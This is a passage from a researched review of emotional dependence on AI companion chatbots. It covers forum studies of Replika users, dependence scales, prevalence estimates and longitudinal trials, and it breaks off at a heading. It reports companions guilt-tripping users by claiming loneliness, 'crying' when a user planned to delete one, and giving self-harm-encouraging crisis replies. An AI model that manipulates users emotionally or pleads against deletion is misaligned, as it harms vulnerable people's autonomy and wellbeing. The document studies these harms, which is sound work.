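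### Dependence among Replika users

Laestadius and colleagues studied the Reddit forum r/Replika. In April 2021 they searched its posts for words related to mental health, such as "lonely", "therapist" and "panic attack". After discarding irrelevant posts, they had 582, written under 500 usernames since June 2017. They used grounded theory rather than testing a hypothesis, which meant labelling what was happening in each post ("Missing Replika", for example) and grouping the labels into broader categories. Negative experiences appeared in 218 posts and positive ones in 144, and some posts described both.

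Dependence seemed to develop when three conditions were met. People wanted support, often because they had nobody else to turn to. Replika provided it at least some of the time, and one suicidal user called it a "lifeline". Replika also appeared to have feelings and needs of its own. Lonely users generally said they had been lonely before they started using Replika, so there is little evidence in the posts that it caused their loneliness.

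Users who had come to rely on Replika reported that its replies in a crisis could be useless or dangerous, and that some encouraged self-harm. A casual user could close the app, but one user with no "real people" to talk to wrote that they needed Replika's help even though its replies made things worse. Others found it "clingy" or "toxic". In late 2020 the developer, Luka, moved many free features into a paid subscription, and people who couldn't afford it wrote about losing a friend or partner.

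According to Laestadius and colleagues, dependence on Replika differs from dependence on social media because it involves role-taking, or considering one's own wishes from the partner's point of view. Replika often told users that it was lonely and had missed them, and many felt obliged to do something about it. One user felt guilty about not talking to Replika enough and imagined her waiting by her phone. Another reported that Replika "began to cry" when told of a plan to delete it. The user deleted it anyway, then asked a forum how to deal with the guilt.

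Laestadius and colleagues think that the social responses described by CASA research probably contributed to this dependence. They can't tell how much, because they had no comparison with a less human-like chatbot. Role-taking also goes well beyond the politeness that Nass and colleagues measured. Someone who writes a long post about a chatbot's suffering has reflected on it, so the response is hardly mindless. It looks more like anthropomorphism, which Reeves and Nass excluded from their theory.

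Replika also told stories about its health, family and past relationships, which added to the impression that it was sentient. This is some evidence that a fictional life can contribute to dependence. But Replika also told users that it needed them, whereas Musona's barista could have friends and a job without ever claiming to be lonely. In one post, a Replika announced that it no longer loved the user and was talking to other people. Laestadius and colleagues interpret this as breaking the impression that it depended on the user. A companion with a full life might therefore seem less needy and make users feel less obliged to look after it.

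Most of the posts describe a single moment, so they can't show whether the dependence or the distress came first. The search terms also favoured people who were struggling, so someone who chatted happily with Replika every night and never mentioned loneliness or therapy would not have appeared in the sample.

### What a questionnaire can separate

Chatbot addiction is not an official clinical diagnosis, and researchers use the word "dependence" for different things. Dagnino, Fante and Passarelli (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed how researchers define problematic AI use. Many treat it as a behavioural addiction, with signs such as salience (the activity dominates someone's thoughts), tolerance (they need more and more of it) and withdrawal. Others study psychological and emotional dependence, which they link to loneliness, anxious attachment and anthropomorphism.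 Dagnino and colleagues conclude that the field is fragmented and needs clearer definitions and validated scales designed for AI use.

The questions in this table are invented, but they show why the choice of scale matters:

| What the researcher wants to measure | A question that could measure it | Someone who might score high without being emotionally dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | How many hours a day do you spend talking to it? | A user who enjoys long role-playing stories |
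| Attachment | When you are upset, do you want this companion in particular? | A user who misses the companion during an outage but copes well |
| Problematic use | Have you tried to cut down and failed? | A user who can't stop asking it trivia questions |
| Emotional dependence | Do you need it to calm down, even when it makes things worse? | A recently bereaved user who needs it only for a few weeks |

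Heavy use is the easiest sign of emotional dependence to measure, but the least informative. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness*, a study of older adults, points out that the same amount of use can mean that someone casually enjoys the AI, gets a little extra reassurance from it, or relies on it as a central way to manage emotions.

Problematic-use scales come closer to measuring dependence because they cover control and consequences. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots*, lists the usual criteria: losing control over the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, and continuing despite conflict and real-world harm. These criteria separate a heavy user who could stop from one who can't. The four-link inference concerns only users who stay because of a bond with the companion, and the criteria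 don't show why a user stays. The reason could instead be comfort, sexual content or an unfinished story.

Attachment scales measure a user's bond with an AI but not whether the user could stop using the AI. Research@SMU (2026), a publication of Singapore Management University, describes an AI Attachment Scale that researchers validated in five studies with 1,259 people from Singapore and the United States. The same group made a separate Generative AI Dependency Scale. Professor Hartanto, one of the researchers, says that without good measures it is hard to know whether a study concerns attachment, dependency, liking, trust or general use.

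A scale with "dependence" in its name may cover more than emotions. Nguyen and colleagues note that the LLM-D12 scale separates instrumental dependency, which concerns tasks, from relationship dependency, which concerns emotions. A programmer who can't work during an outage would presumably score high on the instrumental part. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link Between Social Anxiety and Psychological Resilience* used another scale, the AICDS, and recorded daily use separately. It warns that a high AICDS score does not automatically mean addiction or harm. Researchers who use such a scale to study emotional dependence would therefore also have to ask about harm.

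Scales for affective dependence, another name for emotional dependence, come from research on couples. Laestadius and colleagues draw on work with one of them, the Partner's Emotional Dependency Scale. In that literature, dependent people put their partner's needs above their own, want to be the centre of the partner's attention and can't tolerate being alone. Questions about these traits could detect the guilt that Replika's users described, which older measures of technology dependence leave out. But some questions change their meaning when the partner is a chatbot. People may stay with a partner who makes them miserable because of money, children or fear. A user of a companion app faces none of these barriers, so staying may be a clearer sign of dependence there than in a marriage.

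Measuring attachment and problematic use separately also lets researchers examine how they relate. Dolan describes a study of conversational AI users, which PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* attributes to Shupeng Heng and Ziwan Zhang. People who worried more about rejection in human relationships reported more problematic use. Stronger emotional attachment to the AI statistically accounted for part of this association, particularly among people who tended to see the AI as human-like. This is consistent with attachment sometimes turning into dependence, but it doesn't show that a companion's design caused either one.

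### Whether it is really attachment or addiction

According to Dolan, Onour Impram of Marmara University, Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University and their co-authors examined 12 original studies of robots and chatbots for a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. They found personally meaningful bonds, but concluded that the evidence falls short of showing true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They describe a wide range of involvement rather than a single path from warm feelings to clinical disorder.

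Their standard for attachment comes from classic attachment theory, in which a bond has four functions. For Musona's barista, they would look like this:

1. The user wants to stay close to the barista (proximity).
2. After bad news, the user turns to the barista for comfort (safe haven).
3. Knowing that the barista will be there afterwards, the user feels able to go to a party full of strangers (secure base).
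4. The user is distressed when the app goes down (separation distress).

One of the 12 studies surveyed students who used Replika. Ninety percent reported loneliness, and 90% felt they got moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Replika might have been a safe haven for these students, but those figures don't measure whether they missed it or became more confident elsewhere.

The review covers a small and mixed set of studies, which goes back to 2010 and includes care robots and scripted chatbots. The original search logs were lost, so Impram and colleagues had to check the set again, and they don't claim that it is exhaustive. They conclude that researchers haven't shown that people become attached to AI, which leaves open whether they do.

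The strongest evidence against them concerns separation. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study in which some users grieved after an update changed their companion's personality. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed a Reddit forum for people in relationships with AI and found that about a sixth of the discussion concerned updates and loss. One member had applied for 13-hour shifts to pay for access to an older version of ChatGPT and "get my baby back". Harvard D3, a research institute, describes a study in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member.

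A secure base is harder to find, but one member of the same forum described something like it. The member, who has borderline personality disorder, wrote that talking to people was exhausting, while conversations with a companion called Solin gave them energy to spend on their human friends. The member also wrote "Solin isn't my life" and could imagine living without him. If that description is accurate, this is attachment without dependence. But the four functions may well occur in different people, so a convincing study would have to look for all of them in the same users.

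The evidence for addiction comes largely from what users say about themselves. They report symptoms that are much better signs of dependence than long hours of use. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (UBC News, 2026) describes a study led by Karen Shen, a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia. According to Neuroscience News, the researchers analysed hundreds of users' accounts and found standard signs of behavioural addiction, including conflict with work or relationships and failed attempts to quit. *How AI chatbots keep you coming back for more* (The Brighter Side) adds that some people felt anxious when they tried to stop, and that one had chest pain when not chatting.

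Shen and colleagues, however, distinguish three patterns of "chatbot addiction": role-play and fantasy, emotional attachment, and endless rounds of questions and answers. The last pattern could also occur with a search engine. Emotional attachment is closest to what the four-link inference predicts, so any figure for chatbot addiction as a whole would overstate how many people are emotionally dependent on a companion.

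*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites a survey of 123 Replika users from social media groups, in which people who rated the relationship more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that could interact with a vulnerability to psychosis. Their viewpoint article relies on early clinical observations and does not estimate how often this happens.

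Part of the dispute is about how to interpret the same reactions. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users on a forum expressed grief, anger and a sense of loss. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares this to withdrawal, while an attachment researcher might call it bereavement. Offering the users an equally good substitute would help distinguish the two, because it should relieve withdrawal from a type of conversation but not grief for a particular companion.

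Grief doesn't settle whether someone is dependent either. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss of Companion Artificial Intelligences*, a systematic review, reports that in the 12-week interview study of 25 Replika users, updates and glitches damaged users' trust and triggered grief, after which they gave up the relationship. People who grieve and then leave have shown distress at separation, but they were still able to end the relationship.

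### How common it is

Percentages for dependence on companions range from under 1% to over 60%, mostly because researchers count different things:

| Source | Result | Out of | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 63.2% | 114 donated transcripts | Any of 14 behaviours relevant to overreliance |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 14.0% | The same 114 | Seeking comfort or emotional support from the AI itself |
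| Nguyen and colleagues | 10.5% | The same 114 | Harm linked to the AI or the relationship |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 0.9% | The same 114 | Compulsively returning to the AI |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | 9.5% | 1,506 top-ranked forum posts | Acknowledging emotional dependency |

Nguyen and colleagues analysed conversations that 110 adults donated from Replika and another companion app, Character.AI, leaving out transcripts that were purely role-play. Three to five people read each transcript and labelled every message from the user. The 63.2% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because one of the 14 behaviours it includes is sharing details of one's private life. The most widespread behaviour, found in 58 transcripts, is treating the AI as a genuine companion with experiences of its own. For example, one user asked an AI about its "life as a spy".

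This is a serious problem for using the taxonomy to study companions that display daily lives. Asking a barista companion how its shift went would probably count as a behaviour relevant to overreliance. Giving a companion a job would then raise the score by giving users something to ask about, even if nobody became more dependent. A trial would need to leave that behaviour out or report it separately.

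The behaviours closest to dependence were much rarer. Only one message in the collection showed compulsive return, and only five transcripts contained a message about no longer needing to talk to others. Nguyen and colleagues tested language models as automatic detectors, which worked satisfactorily for 12 of the 14 behaviours but failed completely on these two. Transcripts are also poorly suited to detecting compulsion. Among the 63 donors whose files had usable dates, the median history covered 0.1 days (about two and a half hours), which is too short to show anyone trying and failing to stay away.

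Five transcripts contained 60.7% of all messages with any of the 14 behaviours, so averages don't show how unevenly the behaviours were spread. In one transcript that showed harm, the user felt guilty about not having made enough time for the AI, much like the Replika users in the earlier study. Harm was linked to several behaviours, partly because the taxonomy includes "dependency" as both a behaviour and a harm.

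The 9.5% figure comes from a study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a forum with more than 27,000 members. They collected the 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 and had a language model classify them. About 143 posts acknowledged emotional dependency, while 71.0% reported no negative effects. Posts describing a clear net benefit to the person's life made up 25.4% of the sample, and those describing a net harm made up 3.0%. When a second model classified the same posts, its labels overlapped with the first model's by only about half on questions that allowed several answers, so the true share of posts acknowledging dependency could be noticeably higher or lower.

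Teenagers are a particular worry, but the largest study of them in this report doesn't provide a rate of emotional dependence. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) started with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities. They selected posts by keywords, with extra points for combinations such as attachment and distress, and used a language model to find those that a teenager had probably written. After cleaning, 5,608 posts remained. The model, instructed to prioritise dependence, difficulty stopping and similar problems, then extracted 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts.

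Those 3,930 posts are 0.4% of the original 895,600 and 70% of the 5,608, but neither figure is the share of teenagers who are dependent, because the researchers selected posts for being about problems like these. The study does show that the problems teenagers describe include emotional dependence, replacing human company and falling behind at school, and that they also describe benefits such as comfort and practice for difficult conversations.

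Posts from enthusiasts' forums can't show how common dependence is among all users, even when nobody filters the posts by topic, because dependent users may be more likely to post. Suppose 100,000 people use a companion app and 1,000 of them are dependent on it. If a fifth of the dependent users post on a forum but only one in a hundred of the others do, the forum has 200 dependent posters and 990 others. About 17% of its posters are dependent, compared with 1% of all users.

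The percentage could also be too low, because people who quit an app after it harmed them may have stopped posting, and members of a forum that defends AI relationships against ridicule may not want to admit a problem. Counting posts instead of people also distorts the percentage, since one person in distress can write ten posts. Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected the posts that got the most engagement, which may differ from ordinary ones. A larger sample from the same forum would make the percentage more precise but wouldn't fix these problems.

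Forums are no better for finding out whether a displayed daily life causes dependence. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI described setting up a document that the AI used to randomly generate its mood, health, sleep and recent reading, so that each chat began a little differently. Someone who goes to that much trouble probably cares about the companion already. If forum members whose companions had daily lives were more dependent, it could be because users who were already dependent had built those lives.

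A survey of randomly chosen people would avoid most of the sampling problems. Nguyen and colleagues cite recent US surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Those are rates of use, and only some of these users can be dependent. In a similar survey, researchers could ask users whether they had tried to stop, what happened when they tried, and whether the chatbot had harmed them. They would also have to ask whether the companion appears to have a life of its own, or the answers would be about companions in general.

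## What predicts dependence in studies lasting weeks or months

Even a survey of randomly chosen users would measure each person only once, and some may see their companion as human because they already depend on it. Predicting dependence requires studies that follow the same people for weeks or months.

People's early social responses to a chatbot are useful for forecasting dependence only if they improve on predictions from loneliness and hours of use. If people who treat a companion like a person in the first week become dependent only because they were already lonely, a loneliness questionnaire would have predicted it just as well. Adjusting for hours of use is harder to interpret, because in the four-link inference social responses lead to dependence partly by increasing use. The adjustment therefore removes some of the effect that the inference predicts. If social responses still predicted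 dependence after it, that would be strong evidence, but they could still matter if they didn't.

### Time spent with a chatbot

In a 28-day trial, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and also to personal topics, non-personal topics or open-ended conversation, making nine groups of roughly 109 people. They measured emotional dependence, loneliness, socialising with real people, and problematic use.

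An engaging voice is a strong social cue, so if it had increased dependence, that would have been good evidence for the four-link inference. The first version of Fang and colleagues' paper, from March 2025, reported small effects of voice and of conversation type. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), also found that voice was associated with better well-being than text when they controlled for how long people talked. But in a later revision, Fang and colleagues detected no significant effects of voice or conversation type, although the conversations themselves differed between the groups. A more human voice evidently isn't enough to make people noticeably more dependent in four weeks of short daily chats.

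Participants who chose to spend more time using ChatGPT had worse outcomes, including greater dependence, whichever group they were in. These associations were small, with coefficients between about 0.03 and 0.06 in absolute value. Phang and colleagues found the clearest signs of dependence among the heaviest users, such as the top tenth.

Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the trial. They surveyed 1,743 people who used ChatGPT's voice mode exceptionally heavily and 2,333 randomly selected voice users. The heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did, and they were slightly more distressed when its voice or personality changed. Across more than 3 million conversations, a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones.

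The trial can't show that long hours cause dependence, because the researchers set a minimum of five minutes and let participants decide how much longer to spend. Someone who has become dependent will use the chatbot more, so the hours may be a result of dependence. An outside event, such as a marriage breaking down in the second week, may also lead to both long conversations and a need for comfort. Random assignment to voice or text doesn't solve either problem, because the researchers didn't randomly assign the hours.

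Fang and colleagues also found that people were more dependent on the chatbot and had more problematic use if they trusted it more or were more socially attracted to it, which means roughly that they could imagine being friends with it. This is the trial's most relevant result for the Media Equation, but it is only an association. Attraction would predict dependence only if it came first, and people who have relied on a chatbot for a month are also likely to feel warmly about it. Imagining a chatbot as a friend is also a considered judgement rather than the mindless response that the Media Equation describes.

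### Assigning people to use one

Researchers can avoid the problem with hours by randomly assigning who uses a chatbot. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano did this in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. In a separate study, Chandra and colleagues encouraged 89 people to have social and emotional conversations with a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Pi for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others used AI and the internet as usual. After five weeks, the active users had become more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it.

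We would expect this result if the last link of the inference is weak or takes longer than five weeks to appear. But the study could also have missed a modest rise in dependence, because a comparison between groups of 89 and 60 people can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. It was even less able to detect serious dependence in one or two people. Participants who thought of the chatbot as more human-like were moderately more attached to it.

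In a similar trial, Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a companion app, or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Of these, 155 finished. Four weeks later, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up about whether they had carried on. Forty (62%) had kept playing the games, and 14 (22%) had kept talking to Replika. Six of those 14 were still talking to it at the follow-up.

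Replika was clearly less habit-forming than Wordle for most people, so a chatbot that presents itself as a friend isn't necessarily hard to stop using. But the comparison is about habits, not emotional dependence. Most participants in a paid trial also aren't looking for a companion, so the six who continued are of more interest than the 51 who stopped.

The trial did find one possible early sign of wanting more contact. On days 7 and 14, the Replika group reported a stronger need for support, company or someone to talk to than the word-game group (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale on day 7). By day 21 there was no significant difference. It is unclear whether talking to Replika had made people want company from other people or more time with Replika.

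### A chatbot that seeks a relationship

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, all participants talked to the same underlying language model, but the researchers varied how much it tried to form a relationship. While a language model generates text, its internal state is a long list of numbers. The researchers found a direction in those numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship. Adding this direction made the model warmer and more personal, and subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They used five strengths, from −1 to +1.

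The warmer models joked, simulated emotions, gradually disclosed things about themselves and claimed to have had experiences. Of the large trials, this one comes closest to testing an AI that appears to have its own daily life. However, we can't isolate the effect of the claimed experiences, because the same setting also changed the humour and warmth.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional topics or government policy, and to use a model with or without memory of earlier chats. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later.

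Participants rated relationship-seeking models as more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, by 11 points out of 100 after the first conversation but only 4 after the twentieth. The gap shrank because they got used to the relationship-seeking models and slowly came to like the others. Over the same month, they became more attached. Each week they rated how sad they felt when conversations ended, which the researchers used to measure separation distress. These ratings averaged 6 points higher for relationship-seeking models and rose faster for them. Much of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

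These results are the best evidence that a companion's manner can cause attachment. They also suggest that attachment doesn't simply result from the social response. Participants felt less understood by the model as the weeks passed, particularly if it was a relationship-seeking one, yet they felt sadder when conversations ended. On a scale from "tool" to "friend", relationship-seeking models were about 14 points closer to "friend" than other models, a difference that had formed after a week and then stayed much the same. An early impression could still lead to later attachment in some individuals, but group averages can't show whether the people who saw the model as a friend in the first week were the ones who felt sad in the fourth.

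Kirk and colleagues also looked for attachment in people's behaviour. At the end of the trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Politeness might explain many of these goodbyes, since CASA research finds that people are polite to computers, but something that develops with repeated contact might explain the rest. Politeness should appear after a single conversation too, and the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month, which implies a rate of roughly 28% after one conversation. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the month-long trial or the single conversation.

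To look for dependence, the researchers sorted participants by whether they came to like the model more or less and whether their separation distress rose or fell. About 23% liked it less over time but became sadder to leave it, which the researchers call a dependency profile. They estimate that roughly 25% of people who talk to a relationship-seeking model develop this profile, compared with 21% of those who talk to a relationship-avoiding one, or one extra person for every 23. When the conversations were also emotional, one extra person developed it for every 11.

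These figures are not rates of emotional dependence, because people with this profile may have no trouble stopping and suffer no harm. Most had talked to the model for under an hour a week. Relationship-seeking models had no detectable effect on emotional or social health over the month. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy, but no worse than those who had only one conversation.

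Two other findings are relevant to a companion like Musona's barista. Giving the model memory, which should make it seem like the same individual from day to day, had little effect on most outcomes, even though participants noticed the difference. They rated memory at 84 out of 100 for models that had it and 33 for those that didn't. A setting of +0.5 also produced more attachment than the maximum of +1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that strong displays of emotion or claims of lived experience may put people off when they seem excessive for a machine. A companion that constantly talks about its busy day could therefore be less of a risk than one that mentions it occasionally.

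### Seeing the chatbot as human

None of these comparisons follows a person's social response through to later dependence. Guingrich and Graziano's trial comes closer because it includes a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the association between two things runs through a third. Every week they asked how far participants attributed feelings, consciousness, agency and human likeness to Replika. They then estimated two links:

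1. People who wanted company more on day 1 anthropomorphised Replika more afterwards (0.54).
2. People who anthropomorphised it more also reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships and social interactions (0.30).

Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.16, which was 57% of the total association between wanting company and reporting a social impact. Anthropomorphism therefore seems to matter, but the outcome was how much people thought the chatbot had helped or harmed their social lives. Those who anthropomorphised it more tended to think it had helped, and believing that Replika improved one's marriage, for example, is not a symptom of dependence. A separate questionnaire about participants' social health found no corresponding change.

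The second link is also weaker evidence than it looks. Guingrich and Graziano calculated both anthropomorphism and social impact from the same three surveys, so neither was measured before the other. The link was just as strong (0.31) in the group that played word games, which are unlikely to have changed many people's friendships by seeming human. Some participants probably gave higher ratings to everything, which would create an association between almost any two questions.

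Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, examined a longer chain that ends in dependence by surveying 303 people who already used Replika or Character.AI. The chain runs from seeing the companion as an agent that can think, plan and remember, to a parasocial relationship with it, to engagement, and then to several outcomes. These include attachment, as well as salience, tolerance and withdrawal, which come from a scale of Facebook addiction. One withdrawal question asks whether users could imagine becoming restless or troubled if they weren't allowed to use their companion.

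This chain looks much like the last three links of the inference. It starts with perceived agency, which a daily life may increase, because a barista who makes weekend plans appears to plan. When Hwang and colleagues considered seven perceptions of a companion together, including how human and how intelligent it seemed, only perceived agency consistently predicted parasocial experience. Along the whole chain, a person one standard deviation higher in perceived agency was about 0.25 standard deviations higher in withdrawal.

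In the second part of the study, 110 of these users talked to a plain chatbot once a week for four weeks, and 84 remained in the last week. The same chain appeared every week, with effects on withdrawal between 0.30 and 0.43. Hwang and colleagues tested the chain separately within each week, using answers from the same questionnaire, so the results don't show whether a user's earlier answers predict later withdrawal. A user who already feels withdrawal might describe the companion as more of an agent for that reason. When the researchers swapped the two middle steps of the chain in the first survey, about half of the significant paths remained significant. The chain also leaves out loneliness and hours of use.

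A further analysis of the same data could test whether perceived agency in week 1 predicts withdrawal in week 4 among people who started with equal levels of withdrawal. However, a sample of 84 people would be large enough to detect only a fairly strong relationship.

In the weekly chats, how participants saw their own companion strongly predicted how they saw the new chatbot, even though it wasn't designed to be a companion. Their impressions of the two differed more in week 2 and then became more similar. By week 4, they saw the new chatbot as almost as much of an agent as their own companion, and their attachment to the two did not differ significantly. But withdrawal stayed about two thirds of a point lower for the new chatbot on a seven-point scale in all four weeks. So people can quickly come to respond socially to a new chatbot much as they do to a familiar one, without becoming as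 reluctant to lose it.

### What happens when the links are multiplied

An effect that has to pass through several links shrinks at each one. Take an illustration with invented numbers, in which a social response increases use, use increases attachment, and attachment increases dependence. Suppose each link has a standardised strength of 0.3, which means that someone one standard deviation higher on the first thing is on average 0.3 standard deviations higher on the next. Suppose also that there are no direct effects, so that the social response affects dependence only through use and attachment. Its effect on dependence is then:

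0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

Psychologists would consider each of these links respectable, but their combined effect would be small. If dependence scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, a user whose social response was one standard deviation above average would score only 0.4 points higher. The social response would account for less than 0.1% of the variation in dependence, and a study would need nearly 11,000 people to detect it reliably. Displaying a daily life would have an even smaller effect, because it first has to change the social response. If that link were also 0.3, the combined effect would be 0.0081.

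The real figure could be larger for several reasons:

| Change to the illustration | Calculation | Effect on dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Every link is twice as strong | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.216 |
| The social response also has a direct effect of 0.1, for example through guilt about leaving | 0.027 + 0.1 | 0.127 |
| The social response also increases attachment without any extra use | 0.027 + 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.117 |
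| Unreliable questionnaires hide part of each link (reliability of 0.7) | (0.3 ÷ 0.7)³ | 0.079 |
| Links are 0.6 for half of users and 0 for everyone else | 0.216 ÷ 2 | 0.108 |

The last row matters most for companions. The average link is still 0.3, but the average effect is four times as large because the strong links all occur in the same people, for whom the effect is 0.216. A pattern like this is quite plausible, given how unevenly emotional use is spread among ChatGPT users. A study that reported only averages would understate the danger to the people with strong links.

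Hwang and colleagues report figures roughly ten times the illustrative one. Three links have to average about 0.63 to multiply to 0.25. Part of the difference may be real, because the study was about committed users, and their links could well be strong. But asking about agency, closeness, engagement and withdrawal in one sitting makes all the links look stronger. Some questions also overlap, since a person who describes a companion as a comforting friend will probably agree that they would miss it.

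A shared cause can also make the social response a better predictor of dependence, even if the response has no effect on dependence. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, the desire for company had a correlation of 0.40 with anthropomorphism. If it had the same correlation with dependence, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 between anthropomorphism and dependence, about six times as much as the chain of 0.3s produces. A company could still use such a correlation to identify users at risk, but making its companion seem less human wouldn't reduce the risk.

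### Whether loneliness comes first

Loneliness is the most obvious shared cause, and it may also be a result of using chatbots. Lonely people may turn to a companion and come to rely on it, in which case dependent users will be lonelier than others even if using the companion did not isolate them. Or the companion may make users lonelier by taking up evenings they would have spent with friends. A study is unlikely to distinguish these explanations unless it measures both loneliness and use repeatedly.

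Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults over 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia answered at least one of the four surveys, which were four months apart. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents reported using chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice about life decisions as well as seeking companionship.

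When people felt more emotionally isolated, they tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and when they used chatbots more, they tended to feel more isolated after the same interval. This suggests a loop in which isolation and chatbot use increase each other. But the researchers measured emotional isolation with a single question. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, less connected people still went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

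The evidence that loneliness comes first is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make it worse. According to the abstract, both findings should be treated with caution because the analyses were exploratory. Only 979 people answered all four surveys, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. Surveys four months apart can also miss a bad fortnight in which someone lost touch with friends, began talking to a chatbot every night, and then recovered.

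The study did not measure dependence or how human the chatbot seemed, so it can't test the forecast directly. It does show that a good test would have to adjust for loneliness, which could have produced some of the association between hours of use and dependence in the 28-day trial. If loneliness and chatbot use increase each other, researchers should adjust for loneliness as it was before people started using the chatbot. Loneliness after three months may partly result from using it, and adjusting for that would hide some of the harm.

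It is less clear that loneliness would explain away an effect of anthropomorphism. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, loneliness was almost uncorrelated with anthropomorphising Replika (a correlation of 0.03), but people who wanted company anthropomorphised it more. A lonely person may be too discouraged to seek company, and someone with plenty of friends may still want to talk at midnight. Adjusting only for loneliness could therefore miss the more important motive, the desire for company.

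*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) addresses the problem of what came first differently, by comparing changes over time in companion users' Reddit posts with changes in posts by similar people who didn't use companions. The effects were mixed. This method is better than comparing users with everyone else because it removes differences that were there from the start. But it can't remove the effect of something that happened just before a person downloaded the app, such as a bereavement, unless that event also shows up in the posts.

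The effects of responding socially to a companion may also depend on a person's circumstances. Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who use chatbots that play characters in *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026). According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, intense use was associated with lower well-being among people with small social networks, most strongly when they mainly wanted companionship. Some other intense users, who were proud of using the technology or found it meaningful, had high well-being, so hours of use alone would not have distinguished the two groups.

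People who were more willing to tell their companion sensitive things also tended to have lower well-being, although confiding in another person usually goes with higher well-being. Moon's experiment treated opening up to a computer as a sign of a social response, so one might have expected it to bring similar benefits. The researchers suggest that one possible reason it didn't is that a chatbot can't share anything personal in return, as a human can. Distress could also explain the result, since people in trouble have more to confide and may have nobody else to tell. Lower well-being also doesn't establish dependence, since an unhappy user may still be able to delete the app.

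## Why a visible life might deepen dependence, and why it might not

The studies that followed people for weeks or months are better at identifying who becomes dependent on a chatbot than at explaining why. The Media Equation can't explain why either, because it covers only social responses. Other theories of relationships also cover loyalty, attachment and commitment, but they make different predictions about whether giving a companion like Musona's barista a job and a circle of friends would make users more or less dependent.

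### A character who turns up every day

Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl introduced the idea of a parasocial relationship in the journal *Psychiatry* in 1956. As Hippel recounts in *Parasoziale Interaktion* (2003), they proposed describing what television viewers do as a form of social interaction. They called the performer a persona. The persona appears at a regular time, so viewers can count on it and fit it into their day. Over the months, viewers build up memories of past shows that a newcomer doesn't have, and they come to feel that they know the persona as they would a friend, even though the performer doesn't know them.

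A companion that reports on every coffee shop shift fits this account well. A user who opens the app each night will know the regular customers by the end of the month, and may want to hear whether the difficult one came back. People in the home study of companions based on treasured objects used the diary in much the same way.

Horton and Wohl thought parasocial relationships usually added to a person's social life and became pathological only when they replaced it. Their theory therefore predicts a habit and a feeling of familiarity. To predict dependence, we also need a reason why the habit would be hard to give up.

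Social media might show whether hearing about someone's daily life strengthens people's bond with them. According to EBSCO's encyclopedia article *Parasocial Interactions*, followers now feel closer to public figures through "direct communication and personal storytelling." But if an influencer posts her breakfast and also answers comments, her followers' closeness could come from the replies, or from having liked her before they followed her. Virtual influencers, which are computer-generated characters with social media accounts, would make a better comparison because their daily lives are invented, like those of AI companions. A fair test would show some followers a character's posts about its day and others equally frequent posts about something else.

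Unlike the television persona, a companion also answers back. AURA Lab's *parasocial interaction* points out that even live streaming complicates the idea of a one-sided relationship, because the streamer can reply to the chat. Namvarpour and colleagues note that some researchers find the word "parasocial" too narrow for companions. They suggest that a relationship with a companion seems mutual because the companion responds to what the user says, appears to share a past with the user, and seems to be somebody in particular. An ordinary chatbot with memory already does the first two, so a displayed daily life would mainly add to the impression that the companion is somebody in particular.

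### Comfort and care

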